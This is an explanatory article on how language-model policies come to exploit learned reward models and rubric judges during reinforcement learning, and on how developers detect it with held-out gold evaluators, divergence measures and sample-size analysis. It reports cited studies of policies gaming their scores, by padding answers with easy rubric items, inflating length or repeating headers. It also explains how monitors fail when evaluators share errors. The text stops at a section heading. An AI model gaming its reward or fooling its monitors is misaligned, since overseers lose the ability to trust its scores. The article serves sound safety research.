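# Detecting when a policy starts exploiting its learned reward model during training

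## How a policy comes to exploit its reward model

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scorer rates it, and an update makes highly rated outputs more likely. Developers apply this method to language models late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an answer key or a set of tests. An essay or a medical consultation has no answer key, and its quality depends on accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety. Developers therefore use a second model, the *judge*, to score the outputs of the model being trained, the *policy*.

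A reward model only approximates the quality its developers want. During long training, its score can keep rising after the responses have stopped improving, because the policy has drifted toward outputs that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimization. More precisely, a policy *exploits* its reward model when it raises the score through the reward model's errors instead of through better responses.

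### The training loop

At each step, the policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more probable. The next step samples from the changed policy. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, sampled eight responses to each of eight mathematics problems per step, subtracted that problem's mean score from each response's score, and divided the result by that problem's standard deviation. If seven responses to a problem score 0.2 and the eighth scores 0.9, the update strongly favors the eighth, whether it is right or only sounds right.

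The reward model's score is called the *proxy reward*. Trainers often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. The penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

### Two kinds of judge

A *reward model* gives each response a single number, and it learns to do so from comparisons. In the standard recipe, which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, the starting policy writes two responses to a prompt and a person picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, links that choice to the scores r:

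P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimizes the average, over all the comparisons, of this loss:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the model gives that choice a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13, compared with a loss of 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and an average reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses.

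The other common judge is a language model that grades against a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria, usually a separate list for each prompt. For criterion k, with weight w_k, the judge returns g_k = 1 if the criterion holds and g_k = 0 if it does not. A negative weight marks something the response should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

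R = [ sum of w_k · g_k over positive weights + sum of |w_k| · (1 − g_k) over negative weights ] / sum of all |w_k|

When all the weights are positive, this is the plain weighted average that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses. For example, an invented rubric for a question about a feverish baby might give "tells the parent to seek urgent care" a weight of 5, "mentions fluids" 2, "lists possible causes" 2, and "recommends a needless test" −1. A response that only tells the parent to seek urgent care, and recommends no needless test, scores (5 + 1)/10 = 0.6. A response that mentions fluids, lists possible causes and recommends no needless test, but omits the urgent-care advice, scores (2 + 2 + 1)/10 = 0.5.

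### Why accuracy on a test set does not carry over

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test set, meaning how often it ranks the better response first. This accuracy is a weak guide to what happens in training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from data with different shares of flipped labels, optimized a policy against each, and treated each reward model in turn as the ground truth. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 when they picked the best-scoring of several samples, and 0.61 when they used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), who benchmarked more than 100 reward models in *RewardBench 2*, found that the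 top-scoring reward model can still train a poor policy, especially when the two come from different model lineages.

A reward model that does well on a fixed test set can still fail during training, partly because the policy keeps changing while the test set stays the same. Ackermann and colleagues describe the problem as covariate shift, a change in the inputs a model receives while the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve will do well when tested on more points from that stretch, but it will be wrong further along the curve. Similarly, if no setting of a reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences everywhere, the setting that best fits the starting policy's responses is generally not the one that best fits the current policy's responses. Even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy would not close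 this gap. In a two-dimensional toy task, Ackermann and colleagues found that the reward model began accurate but quickly lost accuracy as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell.

In Wen and colleagues' data, the reward model's accuracy predicted the outcome of PPO training better when the test set paired very good responses with middling ones. Training moves the policy's responses toward the top of the quality range, where an ordinary test set may have few examples.

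### Three causes of an empty reward

Some of a judge's errors exist before training begins. Wang trained small policies on grade-school mathematics against frozen judges, which graded each solution without access to the reference answer. One 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that was correct until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A 3-billion-parameter judge, with a threshold that passed 80% of correct answers, passed about 27% of the smallest policy's wrong answers at step 0 and 86% by steps 101 to 150. Over the run, its acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while the policy's accuracy on them fell from 0.33 to 0.25.

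Wang also ran the recipe with the true label as the reward. Accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy but showed no detectable gain for a 0.5-billion-parameter one, so flat accuracy in the smaller policy does not by itself show that the judge is at fault. The better evidence is that judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at step 0 tended to be exploited less deeply later (a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of policy and judge).

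*Staleness* is the judge's loss of accuracy on current responses because the policy has moved away from those in the judge's training data. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) measured it in image generators, where a frozen judge's rank agreement with an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over a run. Movement does not always have this effect. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, although the judge was calibrated without any of that policy's answers. This was a fairly mild test because the run was short, the policy was small, and the questions had an answer key. In practice staleness and old errors overlap, since a policy that concentrates on the wrong answers a judge accepts also lowers the judge's accuracy on current responses. The error is an old one if the starting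 policy already wrote answers of that kind.

A judge can also apply its rubric correctly and still reward the wrong thing, because the rubric omits what matters or lets other items outweigh it. With one more easy criterion of weight 2 in the fever rubric, the response without the urgent advice scores 0.58, and the one that gives only the urgent advice scores 0.50. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces the incentive to the weighted sum. Expected reward is each criterion's share of the total weight times the probability that the policy satisfies it, summed over all criteria. A correct triage decision may therefore add no more reward than a reminder to drink water, which the policy can produce with almost no training.

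The incentive to add items was visible before training. In answers to 300 clinical cases, naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a paraphrase changes it. During training, rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, and the score on physicians' held-out criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the rubrics they examined, where 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain and 8.6% to correctness and things to avoid. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead.

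The repair depends on the cause. A stronger judge would catch the incorrect sum, and collecting new comparisons or reweighting the old ones can help an outdated reward model, but neither repair adds a criterion missing from a rubric.

### The rise, the peak and the fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of over-optimization. Measuring a policy's true quality at many points during optimization would have required too many human labels, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. A small model then supplied the proxy reward, and the large one supplied the *gold score*, a held-out judgment used as the best available estimate of true quality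 and never as the training reward.

They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters alone and keeps the highest-scoring of n responses; its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

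- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) For illustration, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 and choosing among about 147 responses. At d = 3, which corresponds to choosing among about 22,000 responses, the score falls to 0.75. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Its formula cannot hold very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

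Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000, which gives some reason to trust it. They also argue that simple noise in the proxy wouldn't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward would bring, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true quality (half a point if the two variances were equal). True quality would rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but it would not fall. They attribute the fall to the reward model's failures on responses unlike its training data, which is another case of staleness. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

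Some runs may not follow this curve. The gold model was a reward model of the same family, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. The early rise can also be missing. None of Wang's pairings of policy and judge showed a detectable gain in held-out accuracy, so a monitor designed to detect a peak might not have found one.

### Onset, false alarms and delay

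*Onset* is the training step at which exploitation begins, according to a stated measurement rule. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They define onset as the first step at which two smoothed quantities have both passed their thresholds: the gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. Onsets ranged from step 68, for blessing phrases in medical answers, to step 478, for self-praise in an instruction-following task. The measured onset can depend heavily on the rule. For one formatting bias, changing only the thresholds moved it between steps 301 and 443.

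In the mathematics runs, Wang instead defined onset by the rise in the judge's false-positive rate, measured as a fraction of the largest possible rise. This fraction had to stay above a threshold for two consecutive five-step windows. For the smallest policy under the 7-billion-parameter judge, the typical onset was step 49 with a threshold of 0.3 and step 192 with a threshold of 0.5. Onset is not necessarily the moment to stop training, since in 33 of 42 runs it came before the policy's accuracy on its own training samples had peaked.

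A detector's *false-alarm rate* is the share of healthy runs, or of healthy checkpoints (saved copies of the policy), that it flags. The two can differ widely. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of healthy checkpoints and checks 15 in each run, it will flag about 54% of healthy runs, assuming its errors are independent. The statistical literature often uses a third version, which *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines as the reciprocal of the mean time to a false alarm. For the same detector, this rate is one false alarm per 20 checkpoints.

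*Detection delay* is the number of training steps between onset and alarm. A more sensitive detector shortens the delay but risks more false alarms. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), one rule detects a change 60 samples late, and a more sensitive version raises a false alarm at sample 112. Delay also differs from the error in estimating the onset afterwards. The best detector that Wang and colleagues tested put the onset at step 132 in a run whose reference onset was step 116. But it searched back and forth through logged responses, so the 16-step error is weak evidence of how soon a live alarm would have sounded.

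### Why the proxy reward cannot show the turn

Wang and colleagues write the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. A reward log records only the total. If the average reward rises by 0.1, the responses may have improved by 0.1, or they may have lost 0.1 in quality and gained 0.2 from the judge's bias. The policy update pushes the total upward in either case.

In real runs, the training reward can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training reward peaked at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation interval of it. A reference panel's score also peaked near the end with the strong judge, but with the weak judge it peaked in mid-training, which could not be seen from the training reward. Gao and colleagues likewise saw the proxy reward keep growing, roughly in proportion to d, while the gold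 score fell.

Scoring the policy on fresh prompts with the same reward model does not reveal exploitation either. Lambert makes this point in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, to distinguish over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model fails on new examples of the task it learned, whereas an over-optimized policy has learned to raise the reward model's score and can do so on new prompts too. To detect when exploitation starts, a developer needs a second measurement that does not share the reward model's errors.

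## Comparing the reward with held-out judgments

The most direct way to check the reward is to have a more reliable evaluator grade some of the policy's responses during training, then to compare those grades with the reward model's scores.

### The procedure

Before training, the developer sets aside a few hundred prompts that the policy will never train on. At every checkpoint, the policy answers all of them, and both the reward model and a gold evaluator score the answers. The developer plots the two average scores against the training step. In a healthy run, both curves rise together. If the reward model's curve keeps rising after the gold curve has flattened or turned down, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model.

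The interval between evaluations limits how precisely anyone can tell when the turn occurred. Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated 300 prompts per domain every 25 training steps, and *Rubric Dropout* used an interval of 20 steps. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) collected two answers to each of 100 mathematics problems every 10 steps.

Both evaluators must grade the same answers. The training reward already in the log comes from other prompts, so comparing it with the gold score saves money but can overstate how much the evaluators disagree. In the main medical run of *Rubric Dropout*, an 8-billion-parameter policy late in training had an average reward of 98.0% on its training prompts and a gold score of 28.2% on a held-out benchmark. The training judge gave those held-out answers about 68.5%. So only about 40 of the 70 points between the training reward and the gold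 score were disagreement between the judges, and the rest came from the change of prompts and rubrics.

The prompts also have to be new to the policy. The science training data in that study came from the ResearchQA benchmark, and 335 of the 703 prompts used to monitor training turned out to be in the training set. The researchers therefore reported results on the other 368. The full set showed the same trends slightly more weakly, so contamination can weaken the signal without removing it.

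To keep the curves comparable over time, the policy should also sample its answers with the settings the developer cares about. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the sampling temperature to steady the scores, because that changes the behavior under study. The gold evaluator should stay the same too, and Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists the evaluator's version among the things to hold fixed. If a provider updates the gold model halfway through a run, the gold curve can shift even though the policy has not changed. To catch this, the developer can store the answers from step 0 and have the gold evaluator regrade a small sample of them at each checkpoint. Their average score should stay flat.

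### People, panels and benchmarks

Qualified people are in principle the best gold evaluators, since the reward usually stands in for their judgment, but they are too slow to keep up with a training run. Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs took about a day and a half for some 475 steps, which leaves roughly two hours between evaluations. To check their gold evaluator, they used about 3,200 expert verdicts on 100 medical prompts, one for each criterion. At that rate, 300 prompts would take nearly 10,000 verdicts per checkpoint. Experts could instead judge only whether each answer is better than the starting policy's, which would take 300 verdicts but would not show which criteria the judge gets wrong.

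A panel of strong models can grade answers fast enough to keep up with training. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. One call can cover a whole rubric, so a panel of three needs 900 calls to grade 300 answers. That is still expensive compared with the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* used a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as its gold evaluator. It cost 20 times as much per input token as the training judge, so the researchers could afford it only for periodic evaluation.

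Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with those of medical and science experts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that gives "pass" and "fail" verdicts equal weight. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar tasks. But the answers in that test came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, whereas a panel used for monitoring must correctly judge the odd answers that a heavily trained policy writes. The weaker of their two training judges scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but the stronger scored about 80, so when it disagrees with the panel, it is unclear which is right.

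An external benchmark can provide a check that is independent of the training rubrics. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, without reference to those rubrics. A panel that applies the training rubric cannot penalize what the rubric leaves out, though judging without a rubric can partly address this problem. A benchmark needs no new labels, and a single model can do the grading, as GPT-4.1 did in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. However, few benchmarks match the prompts a particular developer cares about. It makes sense to run the panel at every checkpoint and a benchmark less often, and to save human effort for a few checkpoints where the panel and the judge have diverged.

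A held-out judge's independence from the reward matters more than its sophistication. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length but not correctness. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the answers reached the 256-token limit before giving a "yes" or "no". They also built a diagnostic score for how lawyerly an answer looked. This score depended almost entirely on length, which the reward already favored, so it rose close to its maximum and stopped distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Because the reward was a hand-written formula, the experiment is weak evidence about how learned judges fail, but it is still a fair warning against monitoring a reward with a score based on the same features.

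### Five measures of divergence

Let P_i(t) be the training judge's score for the answer to prompt i at checkpoint t, and G_i(t) the gold score. With n prompts, the *mean gap* is

Gap(t) = (1/n) · sum over i of [P_i(t) − G_i(t)]

The reward and the held-out score can be compared only if they share a scale. They do if both evaluators apply the same rubric, but not if the judge is a reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary.

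With a rubric, the developer can count individual verdicts. Let p_ik = 1 if the judge accepts criterion k for prompt i, and q_ik = 1 if the gold evaluator accepts it (both are 0 otherwise). The *overclaim fraction* is the share of criteria that the judge accepts and the gold evaluator rejects:

Overclaim(t) = [sum over i, k of p_ik · (1 − q_ik)] / (number of criteria)

Underclaim is the reverse, the share of criteria that only the gold evaluator accepts. The judge's pass rate minus the gold evaluator's equals overclaim minus underclaim. At step 600 of the medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, the judge accepted 87.7% of the criteria and the gold evaluator 48.7%, a difference of 39.0 points. Overclaim was 41.5% and underclaim 2.5%, so almost all of the disagreement was excess credit from the judge. In another run, the pass rates could be close even if there were large errors in both directions,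 and the overclaim fraction would reveal them.

Lyu and colleagues measure the share of answers that are wrong but that the judge accepts, then subtract the share at step 0. They count only the increase as exploitation, which leaves out errors the judge already made before training.

Mahmoud and colleagues go further and look only at credit the policy has just gained. Their *exploitation rate* uses two indicators. N_ik(t) = 1 if the judge accepts a criterion at this checkpoint but did not accept it at the previous one, and J_ik(t) = 1 if all three panel members reject it now. With rubric weights w_ik:

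Exploitation rate(t) = [sum of w_ik · N_ik(t) · J_ik(t)] / [sum of w_ik · N_ik(t)]

Suppose that, in the rubric for the feverish baby, the judge newly accepts "tells the parent to seek urgent care" (weight 5) and "mentions fluids" (weight 2), and the whole panel rejects the second. The exploitation rate is 2/7, or 29%. Requiring unanimity makes the measure conservative, because one lenient panel member can keep a doubtful credit from counting as exploitation.

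Counting only new credit keeps the judge's old, unchanging errors out of the rate. But because the policy's answers vary at random, a criterion that it satisfies at one checkpoint, misses at the next and then satisfies again counts as newly credited. The rate can also rise because correct new credits have become scarce, even if the number of incorrect ones is steady, so it helps to plot the two counts as well as their ratio.

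The *rolling correlation* shows whether the judge still ranks answers as the gold evaluator does. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation over the W most recent answers:

Corr(t) = Cov(P, G) / [SD(P) · SD(G)]

A correlation near 1 is healthy, and one near 0 means that a higher reward no longer goes with higher quality. Sahoo and Shenk used W = 128, which covered four training steps. When there is no relation, a correlation from 128 independent answers will still often fall between −0.17 and 0.17, so their final value of −0.020 is indistinguishable from zero. In their run the correlation stayed near zero almost throughout. This showed that the reward did not track quality, but the correlation can show when exploitation began only if it starts high.

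Correlation can also miss exploitation that affects every answer equally. If the policy ends all its answers with the same flattering line and the reward model adds 0.2 to each, the mean gap between the reward and the held-out judgments grows by 0.2, but the correlation doesn't change. The correlation may also fall without exploitation once the answers are all about equally good, because there is less real difference to rank.

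The *regret gap*, also from Sahoo and Shenk, is the rise in proxy reward that the rise in gold score does not account for. With P̄ and Ḡ as smoothed averages:

Regret gap(t) = [P̄(t) − P̄(0)] − α · [Ḡ(t) − Ḡ(0)]

α = Cov(P̄, Ḡ) / Var(Ḡ), measured over the first tenth of training

The constant α converts gold points into proxy points, so the measure also works with a reward model. If the proxy rises 2 points for each gold point early on, α = 2. If by a later step the proxy has gained 3 points and the gold score has gained 0.5, the regret gap is 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2.

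The regret gap is reliable only if training is healthy during calibration. Sahoo and Shenk reported a final regret gap of 1.097, but they calibrated on roughly the first 48 steps, and the run was already going wrong by the end of that period. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. If the two scores move in opposite directions during calibration, α becomes negative, and a later fall in the gold score shrinks the regret gap instead of widening it. The plain curves were more informative in this case because they showed the smoothed proxy climbing from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

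### Why a constant bias cannot separate the curves

An obvious objection to all these comparisons is that the gold evaluator may simply be stricter than the judge. A fixed difference in strictness does no harm. Suppose, as in the sum that Wang and colleagues use, that each evaluator's average score is the true quality Q(t) plus a bias, and that the bias never changes:

P(t) = Q(t) + b_P and G(t) = Q(t) + b_G

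Between two checkpoints the biases cancel:

P(t₂) − P(t₁) = Q(t₂) − Q(t₁) = G(t₂) − G(t₁)

If a judge is more lenient than the gold judgments by a constant amount, its curve has the same shape as the gold curve but sits higher. If the judge's average rises by 10 points while the gold average falls by 3, at least one bias must have changed, and the difference between the two biases has grown by 13 points. *Rubric Dropout* therefore disregards the size of the gap at any single checkpoint and relies on how the curves move.

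A widening gap is weaker evidence of exploitation than curves that move in opposite directions, because evaluators can differ in scale as well as in strictness. If the judge gives one point for every point of true quality and the gold evaluator gives half a point, a real improvement of 20 points raises the judge's curve by 20 and the gold curve by 10. The gap grows by 10 without any exploitation. But this difference in scale cannot make the gold curve fall when true quality rises.

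The argument also assumes that each evaluator's bias stays constant as the answers change. A gold evaluator that penalizes bulleted lists will seem to become harsher if the policy starts writing more of them. So when the two scores move in opposite directions, at least one evaluator's bias has shifted, but the scores don't show which. In *Rubric Dropout*, the answers helped to settle this, because late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which a careful reader would also mark down.

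### Weak and strong judges compared

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and on science prompts, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), changing only the training judge within each domain. Before training, they compared both judges' verdicts on the starting policy's answers with the panel's majority vote. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria, while the strong judge wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%.

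Under the weak judge, the panel's score rose much less than the training judge's, and the exploitation rate climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The better judge greatly reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, although the panel may have wrongly marked some of the remaining credits as incorrect.

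The pattern also appeared in larger policies. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies also earned higher scores from the panel. A policy can really improve while also exploiting its reward model, so both are worth tracking.

The researchers also used language models to sort all 53,447 incorrect credits by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them, as when a rubric requires fluids and rest and the answer mentions only fluids. In 34.6%, the judge inferred something the answer didn't state. The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, such as crediting an answer for touching on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes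 as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. This suggests that the policies mostly found more ways to exploit errors the judges were already making, though new kinds of error could easily go unnoticed in three such broad categories.

As an outside check, the researchers scored the policy on 1,000 HealthBench conversations every 50 steps. Under the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of the gain from training. The panel's score in the same run peaked at step 250. Under the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at the end.

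The exploitation rate was already 39% at the first checkpoint of the weak-judge medical run, but the HealthBench score kept improving until step 200, so a high rate did not mean that quality was falling. For monitoring, the increase from the run's own starting level is more informative than any universal threshold.

*Rubric Dropout* shows the proxy and gold scores diverging on prompts and rubrics outside the training distribution. In the medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The gold score fell more in the science run, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

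The study mainly tested a remedy that removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every step. The comparison also shows that the proxy can score the better policy slightly lower. At step 600 of the science runs, the proxy judge accepted 89.5% of the criteria for the ordinary policy and 88.3% for one trained with about half the criteria removed at each step. The gold evaluator accepted 46.0% and 53.4%, respectively.

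Both studies rest mostly on single training runs. In one case, the second study ran the same recipe twice and got late gold averages of 23.1% and 26.2%, a difference as large as some of the effects it reports. This variation weakens comparisons between training methods but matters less for a monitor, which compares a run with earlier measurements from the same run.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

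The gold score is an average over a sample, so it varies by chance. Suppose the gold evaluator compares the policy's answer to each prompt with a fixed reference answer, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the policy's answer is better. How small a change in the win rate can we detect with 300 prompts?

A simplified version of the sample-size formula in Miller gives the number of prompts n needed to detect a change δ:

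n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a change when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ (the test's power). V is the variance of the difference for one prompt. If each checkpoint uses fresh prompts and the win rate p is near 50%, V = 2p(1 − p) ≈ 0.5. With n = 300, the smallest change the test can reliably detect is (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.5/300) = 0.114, or about 11 points. Detecting a 5-point change takes about 1,570 prompts.

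Reusing the same prompts helps because some are hard at every checkpoint and others are easy, and subtracting prompt by prompt cancels that variation. If ρ is the correlation between a prompt's outcomes at the two checkpoints, V falls to 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models on the same questions and found that V is usually close to p(1 − p), which is half the unpaired value and corresponds to ρ = 0.5.

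The policy can also answer each prompt several times, which averages out the randomness of its sampling. This helps more when sampling causes more of the noise. Wang (2025) found that, for two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, the standard error from the choice of questions was only about a sixth of the standard error from sampling. The last row of this table assumes the same ratio.

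| Design | Smallest change 300 prompts detect at 80% power | Prompts needed for a 5-point change |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts at each checkpoint | 11.4 points | 1,570 |
| Same prompts, one answer each | 8.1 points | 785 |
| Same prompts, four answers each | 4.2 points | 212 |

Reusing prompts halves the number needed without adding any grading. Collecting more answers per prompt also reduces the number of prompts needed, but it means more grading. With four answers each, 212 prompts produce 848 answers to grade, compared with 785 for the single-answer design. The extra grading is worthwhile when good prompts are scarce, as with a benchmark whose criteria physicians wrote by hand. Otherwise, it is better to add prompts.

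The analysis also has to use the pairing. Suppose that between steps 200 and 300, 45 of the 300 prompts turn from wins into losses and 24 turn from losses into wins, so the win rate falls by 7 points. McNemar's test, which Jarmak recommends for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only the 69 prompts whose outcome changed. It gives a difference of (45 − 24)/√69 = 2.5 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about 1% of the time. Treating the same data as two separate samples gives 1.7 standard errors and a probability of about 9%, so a developer who discarded the prompt-level results could easily dismiss a real decline.

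These formulas assume that the prompts are independent, which rewordings of the same question are not. Miller found that accounting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual normal approximation gives unreliable error bars with fewer than a few hundred examples, so 300 prompts is near the lower limit. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) handles paired and clustered comparisons.

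On HealthBench, the weak-judge policy's score fell 1.5 points from its peak, measured on 1,000 prompts. If the change on a single prompt had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible, the standard error would be 0.8 points and the fall just under two standard errors. The peak was also the highest of ten noisy readings, and the highest reading is usually slightly too high, which exaggerates the fall. The decline is believable mostly because the panel's score began to fall at about the same time. The 22-point fall in the science run of *Rubric Dropout* is large enough to be believable without a second measure.

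A gold curve can be smooth and still imprecise. When the prompts are fixed, random variation in the curve reflects only the randomness in the policy's answers (Wang, 2025). A policy that always gave the same answer to a given prompt would produce no random variation, but its apparent gains might still not carry over to other prompts.

Averaging neighboring checkpoints is the easiest way to smooth the curve. Comparing two training runs on 500 programming tasks, Wang (2025) found a difference of 1.7 standard errors at a single checkpoint and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive ones. But with an evaluation every 25 steps, a five-checkpoint average includes results from 100 steps earlier, so a stopping rule based on it will react late to a sudden change.

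## When the held-out judgments are fooled as well

Held-out judgments reveal exploitation only if the gold evaluator rejects responses that the training judge wrongly accepts. They can miss it if the gold evaluator makes the same mistakes as the judge, or if it correctly applies a rubric that leaves out something important. In either case, both evaluators' scores can rise while the responses get worse.

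Suppose that over 200 steps true quality falls by 5 points, the judge's bias grows by 20 and the gold evaluator's bias grows by 12. The judge's average then rises by 15 points and the gold average by 7. The developer sees two rising curves with a modest gap, and could easily attribute the gap to a difference in scale.

### Mistakes that evaluators share

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models graded other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have chosen that answer too. A policy is usually weaker than its gold evaluator, so the same effect could inflate the policy's gold score.

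Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with known preferences. Each judge was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.56. The number of independent judges that n such judges are worth is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

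which gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4. The formula describes how much averaging reduces noise, not how accurate the majority vote will be (it was right 93% of the time). So this panel was seldom wrong, but its members made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. That matters for the exploitation rate, because a mistake that the panel shares with the training judge passes as a real improvement.

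*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss for a panel of nine judges from seven model families, and the panel did no better than its best member. Even a different type of grader may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Shared training data, overly literal reading and unstated grading conventions could each explain the shared errors, and the data could not separate these explanations.

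The grading prompt is another possible source of shared errors. Mahmoud and colleagues gave their training judges and their reference panel identical instructions, so any fault in the wording affected both. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that using judges from different model families did not make their errors independent when the judges shared a prompt.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how this can inflate a gold score. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an outside judge, failed an answer on one of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed it about a quarter of the time before training and nearly half the time after. The related judge still detected a loss of quality, but a smaller one than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

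### A policy that fooled its gold judge

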